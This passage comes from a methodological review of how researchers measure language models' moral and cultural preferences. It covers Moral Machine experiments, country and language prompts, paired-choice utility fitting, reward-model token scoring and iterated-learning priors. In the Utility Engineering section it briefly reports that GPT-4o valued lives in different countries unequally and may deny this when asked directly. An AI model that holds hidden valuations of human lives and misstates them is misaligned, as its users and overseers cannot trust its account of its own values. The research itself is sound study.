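| | 10% pay rise | 50% pay rise | Marginal mean, pay levels equally common | Marginal mean, 80% of scenarios with the larger rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents do not object | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
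| Parents object | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Effect of the objection | −0.40 | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

If the two pay levels are equally common, the AMCE of the objection is 0.5 × (−0.40) + 0.5 × (−0.10) = −0.25. If 80 percent of the scenarios offer the larger rise, the AMCE is 0.2 × (−0.40) + 0.8 × (−0.10) = −0.16. The model is the same in both cases, and each estimate is correct for its mix of scenarios. An AMCE therefore depends on both the model and the researcher's mix of scenarios, so comparing a model with people requires the same mix for both.

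To turn the example into a cultural probe, the researcher would add the user's country as a third factor and estimate the effect of the objection separately for users from, say, India and Germany. An effect estimated within one such group is a conditional AMCE. (The next section explains how researchers instead fit a utility to each option from paired choices.)

### Moral Machine experiments

Most large experiments of this kind on language models have used the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided which of two groups a driverless car should spare when it was about to kill one of them. People from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions there, in ten languages, according to *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024). The site varied nine features, including the number, age, sex and social status of the characters, whether they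 were humans or pets, and whether they were crossing legally.

When the two levels of a feature always appear on opposite sides of the choice, as humans and pets do, the AMCE is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, where p is the share of choices that spare the first group. Human respondents' AMCE for sparing humans over pets is about 0.6, so they spared the humans about 80 percent of the time.

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, compared 52 models with the human results, using 5,000 to 50,000 scenarios per model. Many models shared the human preference for sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. The versions of GPT-4 mostly pointed the same way as people but went further:

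| Spared group | People | GPT-4 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| More characters over fewer | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| People crossing legally | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fit people over less fit | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku reversed more of the human preferences, favouring passengers, less fit people and people of lower status. Updates could also reverse a preference. The AMCE for pedestrians over passengers was −0.7 in an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash and +0.7 in a later one.

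To summarise how closely each model matched people, bin Ahmad and Takemoto treated the nine AMCEs as coordinates and measured the straight-line distance between the two. The closest model was a version of GPT-4, at 0.6, and the median for proprietary models was 0.9. Among open models, larger ones tended to be closer. For comparison, a model that chose at random in every scenario would have AMCEs of zero, which is roughly 1.1 away from people, based on the rounded human values. Claude 3 Opus, at 1.2, was no closer than random choice, although it had strong preferences and shared some of them with people.

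Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, tested whether the match between models' and people's choices depends on language. They wrote 460 scenarios in English, machine-translated them into 107 languages and showed each one in both orders, for a total of 98,440 prompts. For 19 models, they recorded the share of choices that spared humans, women, the young, the fit, people of higher status and the larger group, then measured the distance from the human shares. Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, came within 0.6, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.245 per feature. The distances varied between languages (for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.58 in English), but for most models they were unrelated to the number of speakers.

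GPT-4o mini's choices were furthest from people's, mainly because they were so uniform. For example, it always spared humans over animals. Like the distances used for survey answers, this distance is larger when a model fails to reproduce the disagreement among people, as well as when it chooses differently from most of them.

Vida and colleagues put 6,500 scenarios to models in ten languages, using the website's translations. None of the models reproduced the differences between Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries seen in the website's data. Three gave answers close to random, and only Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers were closer to people's than those were.

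The three studies disagree about Llama 3 70B. Jin and colleagues found it among the closest models to people, and bin Ahmad and Takemoto also found it close, with a distance of 0.7. In Vida and colleagues' experiment it was the furthest, at about 2.0 when converted to roughly the same scale, and it appeared to spare pets over humans and smaller groups over larger ones. The prompts probably caused the difference. Jin and colleagues had the model complete a sentence about whom the car should save, while Vida and colleagues had it type "1" or "2" to choose between two outcomes. If the model typed the number of the group it would save, but the scoring treated this as the group to hit, its preferences would appear reversed. This would explain why it also seemed to favour passengers and people of low status, which is again the opposite of the human pattern. Nobody has tested this explanation, though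 Vida and colleagues suspect that wording caused a similar disagreement about GPT-3.5.

Each conversation contained 13 scenarios in a row, so the model's earlier choices were in its context and could influence later ones. Random order keeps this influence from systematically favouring a feature, but the measured preferences are still those of a model part-way through a session.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The experiments remain useful mainly for showing how much a measured moral preference can depend on the model version and the answer format.

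A related approach uses stories that psychologists have already written. For *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 206 stories from 24 papers and had experts record which factors each one contained, such as whether a harm was inevitable or a person broke a norm. They gathered 25 human answers per story and computed AMCEs for people and models. Newer models agreed with people more often overall, but still weighted the factors differently from people. Since the stories also differed in plot and wording, these estimates are less reliable than those from scenarios in which a program draws every detail at random.

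### Prompt language crossed with country

The survey studies found that naming a country brings answers closer to that country's than writing in its language does. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, examined the same two cues in personal advice. He wrote ten dilemmas, including one about an eldest child who is offered a career opportunity abroad while ageing parents need support, and put them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For nine countries he ran three versions of each dilemma: the local language alone, the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and English with that sentence. The baseline, run for the United States, was English without a country sentence. Running all 28 versions of the ten dilemmas on three models took 840 calls.

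Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The baseline scored 4.23. The table gives the other averages over all three models.

| User's country | Local language only | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
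| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Nigeria (English) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |

Naming India in an English prompt lowered the score by more than a point, while naming Germany raised it slightly. Writing the prompt in Hindi without naming a country had almost the same effect as naming India, but writing it in Chinese or Japanese without naming a country changed the advice much less than the country names did.

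The scoring models were told which country the user came from, so they may have graded the same advice differently depending on the country. For Nigeria, this information seems to have made little difference. Nigeria's language in the study is English, so its prompts that didn't mention a country were identical to the American baseline, and responses to them scored 4.17, compared with 4.23 for the baseline. Adding "I am from Nigeria" to the prompt lowered the score by about 0.4.

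The cleanest test of language compares the last two columns, where the country is the same. The overall averages are nearly equal, at 3.74 for the local language and 3.71 for English, but the models differed. The local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist (p = 0.017) and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist (p = 0.034). GPT-5.4's advice became 0.09 points more individualist (p = 0.097). A standard correction for testing three models would require a p-value below 0.0167, so the evidence that language has opposite effects on Claude and Gemini is suggestive at best.

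Jeripity Venkata's main claim is that the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than people's values in the same countries, with Japan as the only exception. This claim is much less secure than the comparison between prompts. He converted WVS averages to the same five-point scale and reports exactly 1.00 for China on authority and exactly 5.00 for Japan on divorce. If those are the ends of the survey's own scale, as he states, every Chinese respondent must have given the same extreme answer about authority, and every Japanese respondent the same extreme answer about divorce. More likely, the conversion set the lowest country to 1 and the highest to 5. Subtracting such a figure from an advice score does not show how far the advice is from local opinion, and the finding about Japan depends on the same subtraction.

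### Model origin crossed with prompt language

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the common assumption that a model carries the culture of the country that built it, along with the effect of language. They gave eight tasks to American models (GPT-4o, and DALL-E 3 for drawing) and Chinese ones (ERNIE 4.5, and iRAG-1.0 for drawing), in English and in Chinese, with 100 runs for each combination. The tasks came from psychology experiments in which East Asians and North Americans differ on average.

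In one task, the model was given triples such as seagull, sky and dog and picked the two items that go together best. East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, which is related to it, and Americans more often pair it with the dog, which is also an animal. The models showed the opposite pattern, with GPT-4o averaging 8.10 for related pairs and ERNIE 6.04. In another task, ERNIE gave more weight than GPT-4o to collective causes of a worker's lateness, as the human findings would predict, but it also gave slightly more weight to individual causes.

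Hu and colleagues conclude that models have a "machine culture" of their own, which follows neither the developer's country nor the language of the prompt. Their results are evidence against both simple predictions. But they studied only one company from each country, so they cannot separate the effect of national origin from that of other differences between OpenAI's and Baidu's models. To test the effect of origin, researchers would need to compare models from several developers in each country.

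### Sweeps of images and sounds

Hu and colleagues asked the drawing models for a landscape with at least a house, a tree, a river, a person and a horizon, and had two other models count the objects. In their own drawings, East Asians tend to include more objects than North Americans. Chinese prompts produced more objects than English ones (10.7 against 8.9), but the American model drew more than the Chinese one (11.5 against 8.1). When models described pictures instead, both results reversed. The Chinese model ERNIE mentioned more objects than GPT-4o, and English prompts led to more mentions than Chinese ones. An object count may therefore reflect how detailed a model's drawings or descriptions usually are, rather than a culturally typical way of seeing.

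In another of their tasks, the models saw pairs of faces that differed only in how broadly they smiled, and chose which one they would rather be. ERNIE chose the broader smile 78 percent of the time and GPT-4o 60 percent, although in human studies Americans prefer broad smiles more than Chinese people do. The models chose the broader smile more often when prompted in English (73 percent) than in Chinese (65 percent), which matches the human difference.

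Photographs of different people work poorly in such tests, because a young face and an old one also differ in bone structure, hair and lighting. An image generator can render one face at several ages, and a program can combine age, expression and skin tone at random, as in a text scenario. But the generator has its own associations, so an instruction to make a face older may also add glasses or change the clothes, and a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) might respond to those changes. Researchers need to measure the generated images to confirm that only the intended feature changed.

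Many features of faces and sounds are continuous, so testing them at only a few fixed levels can mislead. Suppose a model rates melodies highest at 120 beats per minute, and its ratings fall as the tempo moves away from that in either direction. A test at only 80 and 160 beats per minute would produce equal ratings and suggest that tempo does not matter. Researchers can avoid this by drawing tempo, pitch and loudness at random from their whole ranges and fitting a surface that shows how ratings change with all three. If listeners in several countries rate the same melodies, researchers can compare the shape of the model's surface, including where it peaks, with the surface fitted to each country's ratings.

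### Simulated respondents in conjoint experiments

A model that had learned how people weigh competing considerations should be able to reproduce the results of human conjoint experiments. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, using six published studies with 13 set-ups, about climate migration, climate agreements, immigration, housing and women in politics. For each original participant, they created a persona prompt with the same demographic details and showed the model the same profiles. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two versions of Llama 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they chose over more advanced models because they were cheaper and faster.

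All five models passed the easiest test in every set-up, which compared how often each level appeared among the chosen profiles. Random choices could also pass this test. If people choose a feature's two levels in a ratio of 60 to 40 and random choices split equally, the distance between the two on the measure used is about 0.07, well within the passing threshold of 0.3. No model passed the strictest test in any set-up, which compared each simulated person's choices with those of the real person.

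The models reproduced the AMCEs with intermediate accuracy. They often got the direction of an effect right, especially in the studies of immigration and climate agreements, but were less accurate about its size. Hung and colleagues measured the typical error across all features of a study and set the limit at 0.05, because that is the median effect in 15 highly cited human experiments. The error often exceeded this limit. In the study of climate agreements, the sizes of the simulated effects were far from the human ones. Effects within subgroups were even less reliable.

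Changing the model often altered an estimate by more than its sampling error, while changing the temperature usually made little difference. Confidence intervals from an experiment on one model would therefore leave out the largest source of uncertainty. The six studies are well known, so the models may have seen the findings in training. Hung and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper bound on how well these simulations work, though more capable models might do better.

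When used as a cultural probe, a simulated experiment can suggest which features matter to a population and in which direction. It is much weaker evidence of how strongly those features matter or which group cares about them most.

### Implausible combinations, missing details and interactions

Combining details at random sometimes produces implausible people, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years of experience as a surgeon. A model may treat such a scenario as a mistake or a test, and its answer is then weak evidence about ordinary cases. Researchers can exclude these combinations, but this makes the remaining features depend on each other. In the job example, suppose the researcher decides that parents never object to a 50 percent rise and drops that combination. If the other three combinations are equally common, the average chance of "go" is 0.75 without an objection and 0.20 with one.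 The difference of −0.55 includes the effect of lower pay. Comparing only the scenarios with a 10 percent rise gives the correct −0.40, but leaves the effect at a 50 percent rise unknown.

Refusals can damage the design in a similar way, because they remove scenarios from the data. Across the models Vida and colleagues tested, 38 percent of sessions in Arabic contained an invalid or blocked answer, compared with 1 percent in English. If a model refuses more often when certain characters appear, the remaining scenarios are no longer a random sample, and a difference between Arabic and English may partly reflect which scenarios the model answered in each language.

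Details that a scenario leaves out cause a different problem, because the model may fill them in. "Your parents object" could suggest that the parents are ill or depend on the user's income. The measured effect of the objection would then include the effect of illness, and the model might do this more often for a user from India than for one from Germany. The researcher can separate the two effects by stating the parents' health in the scenario and varying it as a further factor.

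In the ten dilemmas in Jeripity Venkata's study, an answer that appears to show a cultural preference may have another cause. In one dilemma, the user has been anxious for almost a year, a doctor recommends a therapist, and the family objects out of shame. The study counts advice to see the therapist as individualist, but the advice could equally come from a tendency to defer to doctors. Varying the doctor's recommendation and the severity of the symptoms could distinguish between these explanations.

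Even when the design includes every relevant detail, an average can hide effects that differ between scenarios. In the job example, the objection's effect is 0.30 smaller when the pay rise is large, which the AMCE alone would not show. Researchers can estimate this kind of dependence, called an interaction, by comparing conditional AMCEs, but this takes more data because each one is estimated from only part of the sample.

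In the task with seagulls and dogs, language changed each model's scores for related pairs by about one and a half points, but in opposite directions, so the average across the two models barely changed. Hu and colleagues report averages of 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English. ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English, so GPT-4o must have scored about 8.90 in Chinese and 7.30 in English. Only GPT-4o's scores changed in the direction the human findings would predict.

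## Repeated choices between two options

A chat model asked to rate obedience, independence and good manners from 1 to 10 may well give all three an 8. If it must choose between two of them, it has to pick one, and researchers can use many such choices to place all the options on a common scale. Scenario experiments estimate the effect of one feature across many descriptions, while paired choices can give each option a utility, a number fitted so that differences between the numbers predict the choices.

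### From choices to utilities

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of choosing option i over option j depends only on the difference between their utilities, uᵢ and uⱼ:

P(i over j) = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ)), or equivalently ln[P / (1 − P)] = uᵢ − uⱼ

The second form uses log-odds, which are 0 at 50 percent and grow without limit as the probability approaches 100 percent. Suppose a model chooses independence over good manners 70 percent of the time, and good manners over obedience 60 percent of the time. The log-odds are about 0.85 and 0.41, which add up to about 1.25, so the model should choose independence over obedience 78 percent of the time. If it mostly chooses obedience, the three choices form a cycle, and no set of utilities can fit them.

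The Thurstone model, an older alternative, treats an option's utility as a fresh draw from a normal distribution each time it appears. With mean μ and variance σ² for each option, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution,

P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

Separate variances allow choices to be less consistent for some options than for others. If two means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the option with the higher mean wins 76 percent of the time. Raising one standard deviation to 3 lowers that to 62 percent.

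To fit either model, a computer searches for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. Only differences between utilities affect the predictions, so the researcher can set the zero point anywhere. The researcher also doesn't need to ask about every pair. There are 124,750 pairs among 500 options, but a well-chosen fraction of those pairs can link all the options.

Researchers usually test the fit by measuring held-out accuracy. They fit the utilities on some pairs and count how often those utilities predict the majority choice in the other pairs, where guessing would be right half the time. High accuracy means the choices follow a common order that extends to pairs left out of the fit.

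### Why each pair appears in both orders

Showing each pair in both orders lets a researcher measure the position bias described earlier, as well as balance it out. On the log-odds scale, the researcher adds a position effect c when option i comes first and subtracts it when i comes second:

log-odds of choosing i = (uᵢ − uⱼ) ± c

Suppose an option wins 80 percent of the time when shown first and 60 percent when shown second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. The preference is half their sum, 0.90, and the position effect is half their difference, 0.49. Without the position effect, the option would win 71 percent of the time. A researcher who tested only one order would have recorded 80 or 60 percent and could not have told how much of that was due to position.

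Many researchers average the two percentages, which gives 70 percent here and does little harm. The average misleads when the position effect is large. With a preference of 0.5 and a position effect of 5, the option wins 99.6 percent of the time when first and 1.1 percent when second. The average is 50.3 percent, which looks like indifference, although the preference alone would produce 62 percent. Ten samples in each order would most likely give ten wins when the option is first and none when it is second, so only the token probabilities could reveal the preference.

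### Utility Engineering

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known use of these methods on language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt presents two outcomes as observations about the state of the world, and the model must answer "A" or "B" to show which implied state it would prefer. They tested 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and many versions of Llama and Qwen, and in most experiments they sampled ten answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1.

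The researchers first asked about randomly chosen pairs, with every outcome appearing equally often, and fitted a Thurstone model to the answers. They then paired outcomes that had similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far, asked about those pairs, and fitted the model again. This directed more of the questions to pairs whose order was still uncertain.

Larger and more capable models made more consistent choices. Their fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better, and cycles fell to fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25 percent expected from coin flips. The utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow, and that models do more than repeat biases from their training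 data.

Some models answered "A" to certain pairs in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. GPT-4o did so when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it chose the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000. Averaging over the two orders also made the utilities fit better. This shows that a position effect can coexist with real preferences. But a constant push towards "A" would produce the same pattern even if the model were not using "A" to express indifference, because the push would decide close cases and be outweighed by strong preferences.

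The most widely applicable finding for cultural research, and the most fragile, concerns exchange rates between human lives. The researchers asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country X:

U(N lives in X) = a ln N + b

They then calculated how many lives in one country have the same utility as a given number in another. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States equalled one in Japan. The same model may deny valuing lives differently by country when asked directly. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is exp(gap in b / a), so a modest error in the gap causes a large error in the rate, and the direction of a difference is more trustworthy than its size. For example, with a = 0.5 (an invented value), a gap of 1.15 gives a rate of about ten to one, and a gap of 0.80 gives about five to one.

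### How far a good fit supports talk of a value system

A good fit shows that a model's choices are not unrelated answers to separate questions. It is weaker evidence that the ranking reflects the model's own values, partly because many of the 500 outcomes are easy to rank. Almost any system that had learned from text which events people welcome would rank a kayak above an asteroid strike. High accuracy on such pairs is little evidence that the model ranks obedience and independence consistently, although the extra questions about close pairs make the overall test harder.

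A second difficulty is that one model can produce several coherent rankings. To compare models with politicians, Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to the answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. The weights were the same each time, so the fitted utilities depended on the prompt as well as the model. Utilities fitted without a persona likewise describe the model's default answers, which post-training can shape.

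The researchers tested whether this default survives other changes. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, utilities remained highly correlated across seven languages, different option labels, typing errors and long stretches of unrelated computer code. These checks support the view that the default is stable in those two models, but none of them varied whom the model was supposed to answer as.

The larger models' utilities were also more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping pretraining text. But all their models were chat models, so similar post-training could also be responsible. The study gives good evidence that capable chat models rank outcomes consistently under a default prompt. Before calling this ranking a value system in a stronger sense, we would also want to know whether it predicts what the models do, which a later section examines.

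### Numbers, names and invented cities

When neither option is obviously better, a model's consistent taste is easier to separate from its knowledge of what people generally think is good. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied three kinds of item. They drew 200 numbers at random from 0 to 999, took the 100 most common female and 100 most common male names from the 2020 United States census, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash invent 200 city names, later removing one duplicate.

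The researchers arranged the items of each kind in a random circle and paired neighbours, so that every item appeared in two pairs. They used a language model to expand the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" into 50 wordings. Each model compared 200 pairs in both orders with all 50 wordings, making 20,000 comparisons per kind of item. The models had to answer with the chosen item itself rather than a letter, which avoids a bias towards "A".

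The researchers defined 29 features, such as whether a number is prime, how common a name was among babies born in a certain year, and whether an item came first. For each feature, they took the pairs in which it favoured one item and recorded how often that item was chosen. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Favoured item | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 Mini | Qwen 3.5 35B |
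|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger number | 70 | 78 | 79 | 76 | 72 |
| Prime number | 64 | 60 | 62 | 73 | 72 |
| Name more common among babies of 2020 | 72 | 75 | 65 | 67 | 75 |
| Name more common among babies of 1960 | 40 | 34 | 42 | 34 | 37 |
| Name more common in the 2020 census | 52 | 49 | 51 | 45 | 50 |
| Name starting with a vowel | 76 | 74 | 60 | 74 | 75 |
| Name shown first | 52 | 51 | 82 | 51 | 57 |

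The models' preferences among names seem to follow the fashion of a particular time and place. All five models favoured names that were fashionable for American babies in 2020 and disfavoured those fashionable in 1960. The number of living Americans with a name made almost no difference, though it should have mattered if the models had simply picked the more familiar name.

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name shown 82 percent of the time. Each pair appeared in both orders, so this bias pulls its other percentages for names towards 50, which may explain why its preferences among names look weaker than the other models' preferences.

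The title refers to people's tendency to match the invented word "bouba" with round shapes and "kiki" with spiky ones. People's names with a larger share of soft "bouba" letters won 53 to 62 percent of the time, and city names with more of them won 57 to 61 percent. Longer city names won only 39 to 43 percent of the time, while the length of a person's name hardly mattered.

#### The random-ordering baseline

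The 20,000 comparisons cover only 200 different pairs. If all the comparisons were independent, a win rate of 50 percent would have a standard error of 0.35 percentage points, but counting each pair as one observation raises it to about 3.5 points. Blumer and colleagues therefore counted each pair once in their significance tests.

They also built a baseline to check whether a hidden preference could produce these patterns by chance. They ranked the items randomly, decided every pair by that ranking, and calculated each feature's win rate. They repeated this 25,000 times to see how far the win rates differ from 50 percent when the ranking has nothing to do with the feature. In one such ranking, larger numbers had a win rate of only 41 percent. The difference can be greater for features that separate few pairs, but a random ranking would be very unlikely to produce the models' 70 to 79 percent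 for larger numbers.

#### Separating overlapping features

A larger number often has a larger sum of digits as well, so its raw win rate does not show which feature matters. Blumer and colleagues addressed this with a regression in which an item's utility is the sum of its features' effects:

uᵢ = β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + …

This is a Bradley–Terry model that uses features instead of a separate utility for each item, so it can also predict choices between new items. The researchers tested it on new pairs that differed in one feature but were otherwise as similar as possible. Its predictions correlated with the actual win rates at 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names. The preference for names popular in 2020 persisted in this test.

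The results for multiples of ten conflict. These numbers won between 37 and 52 percent of the time in the main data, but in the matched pairs, being a multiple of ten raised the win rate by more than 30 points. No pair can isolate this effect, because the study also has features for multiples of 2 and of 5, and any number with both features is a multiple of ten. The evidence does not show that models either like or avoid round numbers.

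#### How wording turned preferences on and off

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers calculated win rates for selected features separately under each wording. For every feature tested, the win rates varied between wordings more than chance would produce, and for some features the favoured side changed. Asking which item the model "would put first" overwhelmingly produced the alphabetically earlier name or the smaller number. That effect is easy to understand, but "Please identify your preferred option" also gave unusual results for no clear reason. Instructions like this tended to favour the item shown first.

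The sensitivity differed between models. Wording explained 19.5 percent of the variance in Claude Haiku's choices between numbers, and only 3.6 percent in Gemini 3 Flash's, which was not distinguishable from chance. (A later section covers tests of wording in general.)

In a separate test, Blumer and colleagues looked for the ranking that contradicted the fewest choices. For numbers, only 0.2 percent of choices conflicted with the best ranking under the "put first" wording, compared with a third when the model was asked which number it would "personally fancy". The most coherent choices came from a question that the model answered by sorting. This weakens any argument that infers values from coherent choices, including the one in *Utility Engineering*, because a rule that doesn't involve values can also produce choices that utilities fit almost perfectly.

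The city names show another way a researcher's procedure can affect the result. Gemini had invented them in runs that shared a theme, such as four names based on seasons. It later favoured ancient cities, mythological places and locations from the computer game *The Sims 4* over names based on medieval trades or chess. If the list had contained other themes, Gemini's choices might have suggested other tastes.

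### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Paired choices reveal preferences only among the options a researcher lists. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used reward models to search for preferred answers without such a list. Developers usually use the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward model to the choices between responses that they collect for post-training. The reward model then gives any response to a prompt a single score, which is in effect the response's utility to the people who made the choices.

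The researchers had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Google's Gemma have about 256,000 tokens and those built on Llama 3 about 128,000. Two reward models from the same developer ranked the tokens noticeably differently. The one based on Gemma ranked words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope" highest, while the one based on Llama ranked "freedom" first and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly.

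When the researchers tried the same search with the next-word probabilities of chat models, common opening words such as "The" and "A" ranked highest. A next-word probability depends on both how suitable a word is and how often it occurs in that position, so ranking the vocabulary by probability can mostly reflect word frequency.

Reward scores reduce this problem but don't remove it. More frequent words scored higher in all ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing, and in seven when it asked for the "worst". Part of this effect occurs because positive words are common. After the researchers controlled for whether a word is positive or negative, the effect remained significant in two models for "best" and in eight for "worst".

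Asking for both the best and the worst thing helps separate the two influences. Suppose a word scores 3 as the best thing and −1 as the worst (invented figures). Half the difference, 2, estimates how favourably the model scores the word's meaning. Half the sum, 1, estimates how well the word scores as an answer to either question, because it is common or for some other reason. The same calculation is used for position effects. These estimates are approximate because the reward models did not treat "worst" as the exact opposite of "best". "Depends" and "impossible" scored well on both questions, so a high score on one question alone is not evidence of a preference.

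Low scores can mislead as well. Several reward models gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that these words occur unusually often in responses that raters rejected as unsafe. The models may then have learned to penalise the words themselves, although the raters objected to what the responses said about the groups.

The researchers compared the scores with about 1.8 million paired choices among people, things and concepts that 12,515 volunteers had made on a website. The average rank correlation between the reward models and the volunteers was 0.29, which means they put about 65 percent of pairs in the same order. The reward models agreed with each other on about 78 percent. The volunteers ranked "Universe" first, while the reward models ranked it 320th on average. The site's users do not represent any country, so the comparison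 shows only how the models differ from this group.

These preferences can come from pretraining as well as from raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models based on Llama favoured words for agency, such as those about freedom and achievement, while those based on Gemma favoured words for communion, such as those about love and connection. The same contrast appeared in the underlying chat models and in the pretrained models before them. One of the study's methods treats the difference between two language models as a reward score. If the score compares the log-probabilities that the two models give the same word, the word's general frequency should largely cancel out, since it raises both. The score then shows which model favours freedom more strongly, but not whether either model favours freedom over love.

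### Feeding answers back into the prompt

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, recover a different kind of distribution, the model's prior. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is what someone expects before seeing any data. To find GPT-4's prior for how long men live, they told it a man's current age and asked what age he would reach. A program then drew a random age between 1 and the answer and used it as the current age in the next prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 such steps at a temperature of 1.

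Let h be the lifespan and d the current age. If the model samples its answers as a Bayesian would, it draws h with probability p(h | d), and the program draws the next d from p(d | h). Once the lifespans follow the prior p(h), another round leaves them unchanged:

Σ p(h) p(d | h) p(h′ | d) = Σ p(d) p(h′ | d) = p(h′)

The first sum is over h and d, and the second is over d alone. Under fairly general conditions, the chains converge to this distribution whatever the first prompt is.

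GPT-4's distributions peaked in about the same places as those from earlier human experiments for lifespans, film earnings, the length of poems and three other quantities. Zhu and Griffiths had to compare them by eye because the human results were available only as graphs. People tend to overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, and GPT-4's distribution was more realistic. The chains gave different distributions for different quantities, so they were not just recovering how often each number occurs in text.

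The method depends on the model sampling its answers in proportion to p(h | d). *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows what can go wrong in another of the tasks, where the prompt reports how many of ten coin flips were heads and the model predicts the number in 100 flips. The program uses this prediction to draw ten new flips. GPT-4's chains had ended near 0 or 100 percent heads, as if its prior were that most coins are extremely biased.

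But suppose a model has no prior and just copies the proportion, so that three heads in ten become 30 in 100. Random variation then moves the proportion up and down until a draw gives ten heads or none, after which it can never change. The procedure alone therefore creates the two peaks. Because the average across chains stays constant, chains that start at three heads end at all heads 30 percent of the time and at all tails 70 percent.

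Cui and Yu therefore recommend starting chains from different values, because a final distribution that depends on the starting value is not a prior. GPT-4o mini failed this test on coins, and its results matched the prediction for copying. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's chains settled around 50 percent heads from every start. GPT-4o's chains always ended at all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads, which left all heads as the only value where a chain could get stuck. Cui and Yu do not regard this as evidence that GPT-4o's prior favors such coins.

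All six of their models passed on lifespans. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, since a model that always answered 80 for any younger man would also pass. Its chains would settle on 80 at once, with no spread. Chat models tend to repeat the same answer to a prompt, so the centre of a distribution obtained this way is more reliable than its width.

Even a correctly recovered prior describes what the model expects, which may differ from what it favours. A researcher could tell a model that four of ten parents in Nigeria chose obedience as an important quality, ask how many of 100 would, and feed back a new sample of ten drawn at the rate it gives. Repeating this would yield an attributed distribution, the model's expectation about Nigerian parents, but would not show whether its own default answer favours obedience. The researcher would also have to start some chains from one parent in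 ten and others from nine in ten, to detect a model that merely copies the proportion. Such a model would end with all parents choosing obedience in 10 percent of the first chains and 90 percent of the second.

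## How many dimensions the learned preferences have

Utilities place every option on a single line, which can be enough to describe what one model picks under one prompt, but describing a population takes more than one dimension. Knowing that someone wants children to learn obedience, for example, reveals only a little about whether they trust strangers or worry about the climate. Researchers have therefore asked whether a model's answers vary in as many ways as people's do. They estimate effective dimensionality, the number of roughly independent patterns needed to describe a set of answers. A model can match people's average answer to every question and still fail this test if its simulated people combine their attitudes in fewer ways than real people do.

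### What counts as a respondent

Researchers estimate the number of dimensions from a table with one row per respondent and one column per question. The meaning of a dimension depends on who the respondents are. If they are personas that a single model was prompted to adopt, a dimension is a pattern across simulated people, for example that those who favour obedience also tend to be religious. If they are different models giving their default answers, a dimension is a way in which models differ from each other.

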